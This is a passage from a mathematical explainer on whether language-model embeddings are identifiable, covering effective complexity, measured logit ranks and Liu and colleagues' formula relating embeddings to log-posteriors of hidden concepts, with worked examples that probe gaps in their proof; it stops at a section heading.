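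Even without such shrinkage, an invertible matrix may be close to a singular one. Let the unembedding of "barked" be (0, 0), that of "is" be (1, 0) and that of "was" be (1, 0.01). The columns of D are (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), and its determinant is 0.01, so D is invertible. Solving for the embedding gives

f₁ = log-odds of "is",
f₂ = 100 × (log-odds of "was" − log-odds of "is").

The embedding is (2, 1) if the log-odds are 2 and 2.01, but (2, 3) if they are 2 and 2.03. An error of 0.02 in the second log-odds therefore moves the embedding by 2 and turns it by about 30 degrees. Yet no token's probability changes by more than about half a percentage point, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions is about 0.00005.

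In general, the error can grow by a factor of up to 1/σ, where σ is the smallest singular value of D (the smallest factor by which D stretches any vector). In this example, 1/σ is about 141. The factor doesn't matter if two models make exactly the same predictions, because the error is then zero. But the predictions of trained models are only roughly equal, so a large factor can make the theorem useless for them.

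A large vocabulary helps. If we add the token "are" with the unembedding (0, 1), we can build D from "is" and "are" instead. D is then the identity matrix, and an error of 0.02 in the log-odds remains an error of 0.02 in the embedding. Small errors in the log-odds still become large errors in the embedding only when every token's unembedding difference is small in the same direction. The unembeddings have the same problem when the prompts vary too little in some direction. If the thousand novels slightly affect the predictions despite the final instruction, the rank of the table may rise, but the new constraints on the unembeddings are weak.

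### What goes wrong when the condition fails

Marconato and colleagues give a counterexample with three tokens, whose unembeddings are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). These vectors span the plane, but the tokens are not varied enough, because with the first token as reference, the differences are (0, 1) and (0, −1), which both lie on the vertical axis.

After a prompt with the embedding (a, b), the tokens' scores are a, a + b and a − b. The log-odds are b and −b. The first coordinate raises all three scores equally, and the softmax function ignores such a shift, so a second model could replace a with anything at all. Marconato and colleagues add a cosine wave to it. Squaring it makes the arithmetic easier:

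| Prompt | First model | Second model | Log-odds in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0, 0 |
| x2 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1, −1 |
| x3 | (2, 2) | (4, 2) | 2, −2 |

In the first model, x2 lies halfway between x1 and x3. In the second, x2 is at (1, 1), but the halfway point is (2, 1). Linear maps preserve halfway points, so no linear map relates the two models. A researcher who found that some concept follows a straight line in the first model would learn nothing from this about the second. The second coordinate, which affects the predictions, is the same in both models.

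### Effective complexity

The counterexample suggests rescuing the theorem by discarding whatever cannot affect the predictions and comparing the rest, as Marconato and colleagues do in their general theorem.

Let S be the space spanned by a model's embeddings and T the space spanned by its unembedding differences. Write P_S and P_T for the orthogonal projections onto them. Embeddings already lie in S and unembedding differences in T, so the projections change neither, and

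f(x)·(g(y) − g(y0)) = f(x)·P_S P_T (g(y) − g(y0)).

Any part of an embedding that is perpendicular to T drops out of every log-odds, as does any part of an unembedding difference that is perpendicular to S. To isolate what remains, project all of T onto S and call the result S\*, and project all of S onto T and call the result T\*. The log-odds depend only on the projection of the embedding onto S\* and the projection of the unembedding difference onto T\*. These two spaces have the same dimension,

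dim S − dim(S ∩ T⊥),

where T⊥ contains the vectors perpendicular to T. Marconato and colleagues call this number the effective complexity of the model. In the counterexample, S is the plane and T is the vertical axis. T⊥ is the horizontal axis, which lies inside S, so the effective complexity is 2 − 1 = 1.

S\* and T\* need not be the same space. Consider a model with three coordinates in which "barked" has the unembedding (0, 0, 0), "is" has (0, 1, 1) and "are" has (0, −1, −1). Suppose that the third coordinate of every embedding is zero. S is then the plane of the first two coordinates, and T is the line through (0, 1, 1). Projecting T onto S gives the line through (0, 1, 0), which is S\*. Projecting S onto T gives all of T, so T\* is the line through (0, 1, 1). The effective complexity is 1, and a model with only one coordinate can make the same predictions if its unembeddings are 0,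 2 and −2:

| Prompt | Embedding | Projection onto S\* | One-coordinate embedding | Log-odds of "is", "are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The dog" | (5, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | 1 | 2, −2 |
| "The dogs" | (1, −2, 0) | (0, −2, 0) | −1 | −2, 2 |
| "The sheep" | (9, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0, 0 |

No linear map turns the one-coordinate embeddings into the full three-coordinate ones, because it would have to send 0 to (9, 0, 0). But the projected embeddings are the one-coordinate embeddings multiplied by (0, 2, 0).

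Marconato and colleagues prove that this always happens. Take two models with the same vocabulary and any widths, and mark the second model's spaces and vectors with a prime. The models make equal predictions if and only if they have the same effective complexity and there are matrices M and N, invertible between the projected spaces, such that for every prompt and token

P_S\* f(x) = M P_S\*′ f′(x),
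P_T\* (g(y) − g(y0)) = N P_T\*′ (g′(y) − g′(y0)),

with MᵀN = P_S\*′ P_T\*′. In the example, M is the column (0, 2, 0), N is the column (0, ½, ½), and MᵀN = 1. When both models have the same width and the embeddings and unembedding differences span the whole space, every projection is the identity. N is then the inverse transpose of M, and we are back at the original theorem.

The proof starts from the log-odds, as before. It then takes enough tokens to span T and uses a pseudo-inverse in place of the earlier proof's ordinary inverse. A pseudo-inverse undoes a matrix on the directions that the matrix does not erase. Comparing ranks in both directions shows that the projected spaces have equal dimension. For the converse, the three equations together imply equal log-odds, which imply equal probabilities because the probabilities sum to one.

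Effective complexity depends only on a model's predictions, and it equals the rank of the log-odds table over every prompt and token. A model of width 4,096 can therefore make the same predictions as one of width 2,048 only if this table has rank 2,048 or less. The wider model then fails the diversity condition, and some directions in its embedding or unembedding space have no effect on the output.

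The theorem puts no limit on what a model stores in those directions. Marconato and colleagues infer that distortions there are small in practice, because large ones would be visible. Researchers often plot embeddings with principal component analysis, which picks out the directions of greatest variance, so large distortions would dominate the plots. The plots regularly show orderly parallel patterns instead. The theorem does not establish whether this is because the chosen widths happen to satisfy the diversity condition or because something about the architecture or training limits what the model stores in the unused directions.

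Marconato and colleagues also note two limits on applying the result to real models. First, a softmax gives every text a positive probability, but some token sequences presumably never occur in natural text, so no model of this form can match the source exactly. Second, the theorem compares only models with the same vocabulary. The authors conjecture that a similar relation holds for the tokens that two different vocabularies share.

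### Ranks measured in language models

The limit that the width places on the rank is called the softmax bottleneck. Researchers usually state it for log-probabilities, which include the normalising term −log Z(x). This term is constant across each row and can raise the rank by one. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that a model of width d can match a table of next-token distributions exactly only if the table's log-probabilities have rank at most d + 1.

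The same paper shows that two dimensions are enough to identify the most likely next token and match its probability as closely as desired. If the unembeddings are evenly spaced around a circle, an embedding that points at one of them makes that token the most likely, and lengthening the embedding raises the token's probability towards 1. The evidence for a high rank must therefore come from the rest of the distribution.

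*Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) measured how much rank language models use by training new output layers, with weights of limited rank, on the embeddings of pretrained models. Predictions became noticeably worse once the limit fell below about 1,000, whatever the size of the model. This suggests that models use at least several hundred dimensions for prediction, and that widths well above 1,000 leave the output layer with some spare dimensions.

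Yang and colleagues suggested in 2018 that text might need a higher rank than any model's width allows. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) tested this by fitting a table of rank d directly to the next-token frequencies in text, with no network to constrain the embeddings. The table matched those frequencies far more closely than even the largest fully trained models in the study did, so the rank limit explains little of the models' error, at least on that sample. The fit may be good partly because a few dimensions can easily capture any distribution concentrated on one token, as in the circle above.

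These results concern the next token only. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, built a larger table that covers longer continuations. Each row is still a prompt, but each column now pairs a continuation with a token that might follow it. Each cell holds that token's score given the prompt followed by the continuation, minus the average score over the vocabulary. The columns for any single continuation have rank at most the width d, but the whole table could have a higher rank because the scores after different continuations could depend on different features of the prompt.

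Golowich and colleagues took up to 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations from Wikipedia and kept 50 likely tokens for each continuation. They computed the singular values of the table, which measure how much each independent direction contributes. In every trained model, the singular values fell roughly as a power law, with the i-th proportional to i^(−α). The exponent α was about 0.536 for OLMo-7b, an open model with seven billion parameters, and 0.374 for the smaller OLMo-1b before any training.

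The squared singular values have a finite sum only if the exponent α is above one half. In that case, some fixed rank achieves any given relative accuracy, however large the table grows. If α is below one half, the required rank grows in proportion to the table. OLMo-7b's exponent is only slightly above one half, at 0.536. The bound on the relative error therefore shrinks slowly with the rank r, as r^(½ − α) = r^(−0.036), and a tenfold increase in r lowers it by only about 8%. Golowich and colleagues also found that the fitted exponents tend to drop slightly as the table grows, which makes it risky to extrapolate from 10,000 prompts to all possible ones.

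Firmer support comes from a more direct test, in which researchers replaced the table with a low-rank approximation and converted the approximation back into probabilities. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's own predictions also fell as a power law in the rank. This pattern held for larger tables but was absent in the untrained model. The approximation improved sharply early in training, then slowly got somewhat worse.

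The rows also reflect meaning. The row for a passage about a German U-boat of the Second World War was closest to the row for one about a German floatplane of the 1910s, and the row for a passage about a Nigerian airstrip was closest to that for one about a former Canadian air base. Many linear relations between rows persisted when Golowich and colleagues shuffled the tokens of the continuations into nonsense. Every pair of trained models they compared also shared many of these relations. The researchers could approximate a model's continuation of one passage with a weighted combination of its outputs on other passages, including shuffled ones. A new prompt therefore often adds little information to a large enough collection of other prompts.

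A follow-up, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), defines "approximately low rank" to mean that the table is close to a low-rank one on average, with prompts and continuations drawn from the model's own distribution. Measurements on OLMo2-1b support this definition. We can infer little about rare prompts from this average, because they could depend on directions that ordinary text hardly uses. The paper also requires the two factors of the low-rank table to have bounded size, which excludes factorisations that use very large vectors to offset very small ones.

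For identifiability, the gradual decline of the singular values matters more than any single value for the rank. If the larger table had rank exactly r, the exact argument for L = EU would carry over. Each prompt would have a summary of r numbers, and equal predictions would fix these summaries up to an invertible matrix. When the singular values follow a power law, however, there is no natural place to cut off the rank. If two models' predictions almost agreed, their directions with large singular values would be nearly the same, but those with small singular values could differ greatly, as the second coordinate did when "is" and "was" had almost the same unembedding.

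## How embeddings can encode the probabilities of hidden concepts

The theorems so far make no assumption about where the text comes from, so they would also hold for models trained on strings of invented symbols. To connect embeddings with the causes of text, Liu and colleagues add such an assumption and derive a formula for the embedding of a perfect predictor.

### The assumed source of the text

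In this model, as before, a configuration c of the concepts generates both the prompt x and the next token y. The concepts may depend on each other in any way, whereas the ICA theorems require independent latents. For example, formal texts could be in French more often than informal ones.

The main restriction is that the prompt x and the next token y are independent given the configuration c. Once we know c, the wording of the prompt doesn't help us predict the next token any better. This is a demanding assumption because c has to contain every fact in the prompt that bears on the next token, and many of these facts are not what people would normally call concepts. For example, after "Agnieszka opened the door, and I said hello to", a likely continuation is "Agnieszka", so c must include the name.

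### From Bayes' rule to the embedding

The derivation starts with the probability of a configuration after both the prompt and the next token are known. Bayes' rule gives

p(c|x, y) = p(y|c, x) p(c|x) / p(y|x).

The independence assumption lets us replace p(y|c, x) with p(y|c). Solving for p(y|x) and taking logarithms, we get

log p(y|x) = log p(c|x) + log p(y|c) − log p(c|x, y).

The left side does not contain c, so the right side has the same value for every configuration that is possible given x and y. Any weighted average of the right side over these configurations therefore has that value too. Liu and colleagues use the weights p(c|y), the probability of each configuration given the token alone:

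log p(y|x) = Σ_c p(c|y) log p(c|x) + b(y) − r(x, y),

where

b(y) = Σ_c p(c|y) log p(y|c),
r(x, y) = Σ_c p(c|y) log p(c|x, y).

Because the weights do not depend on the prompt, the first term is a linear function of the log-posteriors log p(c|x), with the same coefficients for every prompt.

Now suppose that the language model predicts the next token perfectly. Its log-odds are then the true ones, and subtracting the equation for the reference token y0 from the equation for a token yj gives

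f(x)·(g(yj) − g(y0)) = Σ_c [p(c|yj) − p(c|y0)] log p(c|x) + [b(yj) − b(y0)] − [r(x, yj) − r(x, y0)].

There is one such equation for each of the tokens y1 to yd. To write them together, let ℓ(x) be the vector of log-posteriors, with one entry per configuration. Let L now stand for the matrix whose j-th row contains the differences p(c|yj) − p(c|y0), instead of the log-odds table of the previous section. Collect the differences in b and r into vectors b and r(x). Then

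Dᵀ f(x) = L ℓ(x) + b − r(x).

If D is invertible, we can solve for the embedding:

f(x) = A ℓ(x) + (Dᵀ)⁻¹ b − (Dᵀ)⁻¹ r(x), with A = (Dᵀ)⁻¹ L.

The embedding is therefore a matrix times the log-posteriors, plus a constant, minus a remainder. This equation is exact as long as all the logarithms are finite. The approximation in Liu and colleagues' theorem comes from dropping the remainder.

### What each term means

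The vector ℓ(x) describes what the prompt indicates about the concepts, and the matrix L describes what the tokens indicate about them. Each row of L lists how much more or less probable each configuration of the concepts is given one token than given the reference token. For example, if the reference token is "is", and "are" is much more common than "is" in texts about several animals, the row for "are" has positive entries for plural configurations and negative entries for singular ones.

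L depends only on the source of the text and the choice of tokens, while D depends only on the model. A second model with the same predictions has the same L but its own difference matrix D′, so its mixing matrix is A′ = (D′ᵀ)⁻¹ L. The matrix M from the earlier proof, which converts the second model's embeddings into the first's, also converts A′ into A. The embeddings of models with equal predictions are therefore mixtures of the same log-posteriors in different coordinates.

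The constant b reflects how often the configurations behind a token produce that token, and it shifts every embedding by the same amount. The remainder, which is harder to interpret, averages the log-probability of each configuration given both the prompt and the token, weighted by that configuration's probability given the token alone. The remainder changes from prompt to prompt, so we cannot absorb it into b.

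Only the last step, inverting D, requires the diversity condition. In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) checked this condition on three Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They sampled many tokens and used a greedy search to find a set whose unembedding differences were as independent as possible. The singular values of the resulting matrix declined smoothly and became very small only for the last few directions. This suggests that D is invertible in practice, although its inverse would greatly magnify any remainder in those last directions.

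### A case with no remainder

Suppose there is one concept, grammatical number, and the vocabulary consists of "is" and "are". "Is" always follows a singular subject and "are" always follows a plural one, so each token reveals the concept. One coordinate is enough for the embedding. With "is" as the reference token, L has a single row. Its entry for the singular is 0 − 1 = −1, and its entry for the plural is 1 − 0 = 1, so

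L ℓ(x) = log p(plural|x) − log p(singular|x).

This is the log-odds of the plural given the prompt. The constant is zero because each number always produces its own token, so both values of b are log 1. The remainder is also zero because, once the token is known, the value it reveals has probability 1 and the average gives no weight to the other value.

If the unembeddings are −1 for "is" and 1 for "are", D is 2 and A is (−0.5, 0.5). The embedding is half the log-odds:

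| Probability of the plural given the prompt | Log-odds | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.30 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 3.45 |

The embedding is linear in the log-odds but not in the probability. It moves almost as far when the probability rises from 0.99 to 0.999 as when it rises from 0.9 to 0.99, although the first change in probability is only a tenth as large. In the earlier example of "The sheep", 40% of subjects were plural, and the phrase was three times as common with a plural subject as with a singular one. The log-odds of a plural subject are therefore log(0.4/0.6) + log 3 = −0.41 + 1.10 = 0.69. A second clue that is independent of the first, given whether the subject is singular or plural, would add its own term to this sum and move the embedding by a fixed amount.

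Other tokens in the vocabulary do not affect the comparison between "is" and "are". If "are" follows 30% of plural subjects and "is" follows 20% of singular ones, the constant becomes log(0.3/0.2) = 0.41, but the remainder is still zero. The same argument works for more configurations if each has a token that reveals it.

The derivation also works if we take the next token itself as the concept c. Each token then determines the value of c, and x and y are trivially independent given c. The log-posteriors are the log-probabilities of the next token, and the formula reduces to the ordinary log-odds equation. We learn nothing about human concepts from this case. Liu and colleagues' formula describes how an embedding relates to any set of variables that satisfies the assumptions. We cannot use it to show that the variables are sentiment, tense and topic, because that interpretation comes from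 the assumed model.

### When the tokens do not reveal the concept

The remainder can be large if a token is compatible with several configurations. Suppose that "barked" follows 70% of subjects of either number, that "is" follows the remaining 30% of singular subjects and "are" the remaining 30% of plural ones, and that both numbers are equally common. Take a prompt for which the plural has probability 0.99 and compare "are" with "barked". The terms are

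2.30 (log-posteriors) − 0.85 (constant) − 2.31 (remainder) = −0.86.

The true probabilities are 0.297 for "are" and 0.7 for "barked", so their log-odds are indeed −0.86. Without the remainder, the result would be 1.45, which would make "are" about four times as likely as "barked", when it is actually less than half as likely.

This example also shows a gap in Liu and colleagues' proof. They argue that if the prompt and token together determine the configuration, its log-probability is log 1 = 0, so the remainder vanishes. But the average is weighted by p(c|y), which can be positive for configurations that the prompt has ruled out, and the log-probability of those configurations goes to minus infinity. The remainder vanishes exactly only if each token determines the configuration on its own or the two tokens' remainders cancel. The proof imposes further conditions on the approximate case,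 which the next section examines.

### What "recovered" means

Even with no remainder, we may not be able to recover the log-posteriors from the embedding. Liu and colleagues state in their ICLR abstract that the embedding and the log-posteriors match "up to an invertible linear transformation". Another version of the abstract omits "invertible", and the derivation supports only this weaker wording, because assuming that D is invertible makes A and L equal in rank but does not make A invertible.

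In most cases, the shape of A rules out an ordinary inverse. A has d rows and one column per configuration. Twenty binary concepts have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 configurations, while the embeddings of the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 have 4,096 coordinates. A matrix with 4,096 rows and over a million columns maps many different vectors to the same output.

A square A would not be invertible either. Each row of L is a difference between two probability distributions, so its entries sum to 1 − 1 = 0. With K configurations, the rank of L is therefore at most K − 1, and adding the same number to every log-posterior leaves A ℓ(x) unchanged. *Concept Component Analysis* restates the earlier theorem but adds the condition that L be an invertible K by K matrix, which no source of text can satisfy.

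Rank K − 1 is enough for A ℓ(x) to determine the posterior. If two vectors of log-posteriors give the same A ℓ(x), they can differ only by a constant added to every entry, and that constant must be zero because the probabilities in each posterior sum to one. If the rank is lower, A also maps some other direction to zero. We can then take any posterior in which every configuration is possible, move its logarithms along that direction, and rescale the probabilities to sum to one. The result is a different posterior with the same A ℓ(x).

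Distinguishing all possible posteriors in this way therefore requires d to be at least K − 1. An embedding with 4,096 coordinates is large enough for 12 binary concepts, which require a rank of 4,095, but not for 13, which require 8,191.

### A condition that does not depend on the remainder

Different posteriors always give different predictions if the K token distributions p(y|c), one for each configuration, are linearly independent, because p(y|x) = Σ_c p(y|c) p(c|x). This condition is equivalent to L having rank K − 1 when L has a row for every token in the vocabulary except the reference. Linear independence requires at least K tokens, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could satisfy the condition for 16 binary concepts but not for 17, however wide the model is.

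For a case where it fails, suppose a text is English, French or mixed, and the next token in a mixed text follows the English distribution half the time and the French one half the time. One prompt gives these probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, so the text is probably mixed. Another gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so the text is probably in a single language, but we cannot tell which. Both prompts lead to the same prediction, an equal blend of the English and French distributions. Under the diversity condition, equal predictions mean equal embeddings, so no probe of any kind could distinguish the two prompts from their final embeddings.

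If the token distributions p(y|c) are linearly independent and we know them, we can recover the posterior p(c|x) exactly. We convert the embedding into next-token probabilities with the softmax, then solve the linear equations for the posterior. This method needs no assumption about the remainder, but the softmax makes the map from embedding to posterior nonlinear, and nobody knows p(y|c) for natural language.

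### Separate concepts need fewer dimensions

These counts assume that the posterior could be anything. Far fewer dimensions may suffice if the posteriors that occur are simpler. *Concept Component Analysis* considers concepts that are approximately independent given the prompt. The probability of a configuration is then a product of one probability per concept, so its logarithm is a sum. Twenty binary concepts have only 40 of these log-probabilities, two per concept, instead of more than a million. Since the two probabilities for each concept sum to one, a rank of 20 is enough to determine all 40.

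The concepts must be independent given the prompt, which is restrictive. The prompt "Chat" could begin an English text about conversation or a French text about a cat. Even if both languages and both topics have probability 0.5, the four combinations do not each have probability 0.25, because an English text about a cat is unlikely to start that way. The separate probabilities of language and topic do not capture this dependence. Conversely, a linear map cannot generally extract a single concept's log-posteriors from those of the full configurations, because we would have to add up the probabilities of all configurations that share a value of that concept before taking the logarithm.

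Liu, Gao and colleagues tested the smaller count in a simulation with five binary concepts. They trained a network with a ten-dimensional representation, instead of the 32 dimensions needed to give each configuration its own. Linear classifiers trained on this representation identified the concepts with 92.3% accuracy, and they concluded that 32 dimensions are unnecessary. This is good evidence that a narrow representation can hold the values of separate concepts. However, it does not test whether the representation preserves the full posterior, because a classifier can identify each concept without any information about how the concepts depend on one another.

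### Concepts that leave no trace

A concept that does not affect the next token can disappear from the embedding. For example, we can add a second concept, formality, to the earlier example with the vocabulary "is" and "are", where formality does not affect which word appears. If formality and number are independent, both overall and given the prompt, and each of their values is equally common, then the row of L for "are" against "is" is −0.5 for both singular configurations and 0.5 for both plural ones.

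| Configuration | Entry of L | Posterior, formal prompt | Posterior, informal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, formal | −0.5 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Singular, informal | −0.5 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| Plural, formal | 0.5 | 0.891 | 0.099 |
| Plural, informal | 0.5 | 0.099 | 0.891 |

Multiplying the entries of L by the logarithms of the posteriors gives 4.60 for both prompts, as it did when number was the only concept. The result is exact because the remainders of the two tokens cancel. The formality of each prompt is 90% certain, but the embedding contains no information about it.

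If formality and number were correlated, a formal prompt would change the probability of the plural and therefore the embedding. A probe could then predict formality with some success, but only through its correlation with number. Among prompts with the same probability of the plural, the probe would still do no better than guessing the more common value of formality.

*Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) states that a summary of the past is sufficient for predicting the next token if the correct next-token distribution is a function of that summary. A model can discard anything else about the past without making its predictions worse. If the model gives the same vector to prompts with different correct distributions, no later layer can separate them, so its predictions are necessarily worse than optimal. Next-token training therefore penalises the loss of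 a distinction between prompts only if their correct next-token distributions differ. Hong notes that sufficiency for several future tokens is a stronger requirement.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both possibilities with an experiment. The researchers trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which move randomly between a few hidden states and emit a token at each step. Hidden Markov models fit Liu and colleagues' assumptions if c is the current hidden state, because the next token depends on the past only through that state. The researchers calculated the exact posterior over the states for each input sequence, then used linear regression to try to predict it from the network's vectors.

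The first source had three states and three tokens. A linear map from the 64 coordinates of the final layer closely reproduced the posteriors, including the fractal pattern they form when plotted. The map also worked on held-out inputs, and the pattern vanished when the researchers shuffled the posteriors among the inputs. This result shows that the final layer contained the posterior, but it does not confirm the logarithmic form of the formula, because the map predicted probabilities and not their logarithms.

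The second source repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third bit that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has five hidden states, so a posterior has four free numbers, while a prediction between two tokens has only one. Many of the 36 possible posteriors therefore lead to the same prediction. A linear map recovered the posteriors from the vectors of all the layers combined, but Shai and colleagues did not find them in the final layer. Distances between the recovered representations followed distances between the true posteriors (R² = 0.95) much more closely than they followed differences in the next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

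The network needs the extra distinctions because they affect later tokens. For example, the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first random bit was, but the third bit depends on both. A concept can therefore be missing from the final embedding at one position in the text even though earlier layers represent it.

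## What happens when the context almost settles the concepts

The formula for a perfect predictor's embedding ends in a remainder that changes from prompt to prompt. Without this remainder, the embedding would be a fixed linear function of the log-posteriors, plus a constant. Liu and colleagues argue that the remainder becomes negligible when the text leaves little doubt about the concepts, provided two further conditions hold. A source with one binary concept is enough to test this argument, because every term can then be computed exactly.

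### Three assumptions

Take a prompt x and the token y that follows it, and let c\* be the most probable configuration given both. The error ε is the combined probability of all the other configurations:

ε = 1 − p(c\*|x, y).

Liu and colleagues assume that ε approaches zero, so that the prompt and the next token together nearly determine the concepts. Many identifiability theorems require an error of exactly zero, which Liu and colleagues consider too strict for language, partly because different combinations of concepts can produce the same sentence.

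Their next assumption compares the tokens that make up the difference matrix D. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of their absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_c |p(c) − q(c)|.

The total variation distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no overlap. If the plural has probability 0.9 given "are" and 0.1 given "is", the distance is ½ × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8. Liu and colleagues assume that the distance between p(c|yj) and p(c|y0) is of smaller order than 1/|log ε|, which is about 0.14 when ε is 0.001. They argue that a token usually comes from only a few concepts, while each concept can produce many tokens, so replacing one token with another should not change the probabilities of the concepts dramatically.

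The last assumption, which they call the coverage condition, limits how much the choice of next token matters once we also know the prompt:

|log p(c|x, yj) − log p(c|x, y0)| ≤ δ for every c,

where δ also approaches zero. Liu and colleagues justify this by saying that the prompt usually retains enough information about the concepts behind the token.

### How the proof uses them

For each token yj, the proof has to show that r(x, yj) − r(x, y0) is small. Liu and colleagues split this difference into two sums:

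Σ_c [p(c|yj) − p(c|y0)] log p(c|x, yj) + Σ_c p(c|y0) [log p(c|x, yj) − log p(c|x, y0)].

In the first sum, the logarithm is close to zero for c\*, and the proof takes it to be about log ε for every other configuration, so the sum is at most about 2 TV |log ε|. Since |log ε| grows without limit as ε shrinks, the distance between the tokens has to shrink faster than |log ε| grows to make this bound small. The coverage condition limits the second sum to δ.

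One step in the proof has a gap. It requires the log probability of each configuration other than c\* to be at most as large in magnitude as log ε. But these configurations have a total probability of ε, so each has a probability of at most ε, and its logarithm is at least as large in magnitude as log ε. If a million configurations share ε equally, for example, each logarithm is larger in magnitude by log 1,000,000, or about 13.8. Assuming that no configuration is too improbable would close the gap. The gap doesn't arise for a single binary concept.

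A harder problem to fix is that the linear term, the part of the formula that the theorem keeps, is

Σ_c [p(c|yj) − p(c|y0)] log p(c|x).

This has the same form as the first sum, but uses the posterior given the prompt alone instead of the posterior given the prompt and the token. Tokens similar enough to make the first sum vanish may also make the linear term vanish.

### The embedding stops growing

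Suppose that grammatical number is the only concept, that singular and plural subjects are equally common, and that the source makes agreement errors 10% of the time. "Are" then follows 90% of plural subjects and 10% of singular ones, and "is" follows the rest. The constants cancel by symmetry, and the linear term is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the log-odds of the plural given the prompt.

If the plural has probability 0.99, the correct probability of "are" is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892. The log-odds of "are" against "is" are then log(0.892/0.108) = 2.11, whereas the linear term is 3.68. The table gives the same calculation for other prompts, and for a second source in which the verb matches the subject 99.99% of the time.

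| Probability of the plural | Log-odds of the plural | Linear term, 90% match | True token log-odds, 90% match | Linear term, 99.99% match | True token log-odds, 99.99% match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.76 | 1.52 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 3.68 | 2.11 | 4.59 | 4.59 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 5.53 | 2.19 | 6.91 | 6.81 |
| 0.99999 | 11.51 | 9.21 | 2.20 | 11.51 | 9.11 |

In the first source, the token log-odds never exceed log 9, or about 2.20, because "is" still has a 10% chance of following a subject that is certainly plural. The linear term has no such limit, so the remainder accounts for the difference, which is 0.24 in the first row and 7.01 in the last. The remainder grows while ε shrinks. When the plural has probability 0.999, ε is about 0.0001 if "are" follows and 0.009 if "is" follows.

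A small ε is therefore not enough. *Concept Component Analysis* restates the 2025 theorem without the total variation and coverage conditions, but this example shows that some such condition is necessary. With one coordinate, the embedding is the token log-odds divided by D, so it also levels off and cannot be a linear function of a quantity that grows without limit.

The formula does much better in the second source, where the verb has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong about the number. It is accurate until the context is about as reliable as the verb, so it works well when the next token is better evidence about the concept than the context is. But the total variation distance between the tokens in this source is 0.9998, almost the maximum. The distance was 1 in the earlier example, where "is" and "are" revealed the number completely and the remainder was exactly zero. The total variation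 condition therefore excludes the cases in which the formula works best.

### Tokens that barely distinguish the concepts

To satisfy the total variation condition, we can make the tokens less informative. Suppose the verb matches the subject only 51% of the time, so that the distance is 0.02. For a prompt that gives the plural a probability of 0.99, the terms are

0.092 (linear term) − 0.053 (remainder) = 0.039 (true log-odds).

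The remainder is now small in absolute terms, as the theorem guarantees, but it is larger than the true value we are trying to approximate, so the linear term is more than twice that value. The proof only bounds the remainder by 2 × 0.02 × 4.64 + 0.079 = 0.265, which is nearly three times the linear term.

A short calculation shows why making the tokens even less informative does not help. Let π be the probability of the plural given the prompt, and s the total variation distance between the tokens. The probability of "are" is then ½ + ½s(2π − 1). When s is small, the token log-odds are approximately

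2s(2π − 1),

while the linear term is s log(π/(1 − π)). Both are proportional to s, so shrinking s leaves their ratio almost unchanged. They agree to within 10% when π is between 0.25 and 0.75, but move apart as the context becomes more certain. For weakly informative tokens like these, the embedding is close to a linear function of the posterior probability itself, not of its logarithm.

This failure persists even when all three assumptions hold. Suppose that λ, the log-odds of the plural, grows without bound across a series of sources and prompts, and that s is 1/λ². Then ε is about e^(−λ), so s|log ε| is about 1/λ, and δ is about 4s for these prompts. Both s|log ε| and δ approach zero, as the theorem requires. At λ = 10, the linear term is 0.1 and the true log-odds are 0.02. At λ = 100, they are 0.01 and 0.0002. The remainder approaches zero, but the ratio of the linear term to the true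 log-odds rises from 5 to 50.

Predictions do not fix the scale of an embedding, so a small absolute error may not be good enough. In the 51% source, a model with D = 0.04 has an embedding of 0.98 for the prompt above, but the formula without the remainder gives 2.30. A bound on the remainder is therefore informative only if we compare it with the size of D and with the variation in the token log-odds.

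### The coverage condition and constant predictions

The coverage condition has a consequence that follows directly from Bayes' rule. Since p(c|x, y) = p(y|c) p(c|x) / p(y|x), the posterior p(c|x) cancels when we compare two tokens:

log p(c|x, yj) − log p(c|x, y0) = log [p(yj|c)/p(y0|c)] − log [p(yj|x)/p(y0|x)].

The first term on the right does not depend on the prompt, and the second is the token log-odds. If, for some configuration, the left side is between −δ and δ after every prompt, the token log-odds always lie within δ of one fixed number, so the log-odds after any two prompts differ by at most 2δ. As δ approaches zero, the log-odds become the same after every prompt. Because D is invertible, the embeddings do too, and the model's predictions would no longer depend on the prompt.

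Liu and colleagues may have meant something weaker. Their formula covers all configurations, but their explanation refers to those relevant for generating the prompt and the tokens. We might therefore leave out configurations that the prompt makes very improbable. Prompts with singular and plural subjects could then lead to quite different predictions.

The proof does not allow this, however, because its second sum weights each configuration by p(c|y0), the configuration's probability given the reference token alone. In the 90% source, with "is" as the reference, the singular has a weight of 0.9 even after a prompt that makes the plural 99% certain. The singular contributes −3.88 to the second sum and the plural only 0.01, so leaving out the singular would remove almost the entire sum.

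Averaging the equation above with the weights p(c|y0) shows that the second sum equals a constant minus the token log-odds. So if a version of the condition keeps this sum close to zero for every prompt, the predictions must be nearly constant. This result doesn't follow from the weaker reading, but only because that reading lacks the bound that the proof needs.

The formula can still be accurate when the two sums are large, if they nearly cancel. In the 99.99% source, for a prompt that gives the plural a probability of 0.99, the first sum is 13.80 and the second is −13.79. A proof that covered such cases would have to bound the two sums together.

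### Checks on real language models

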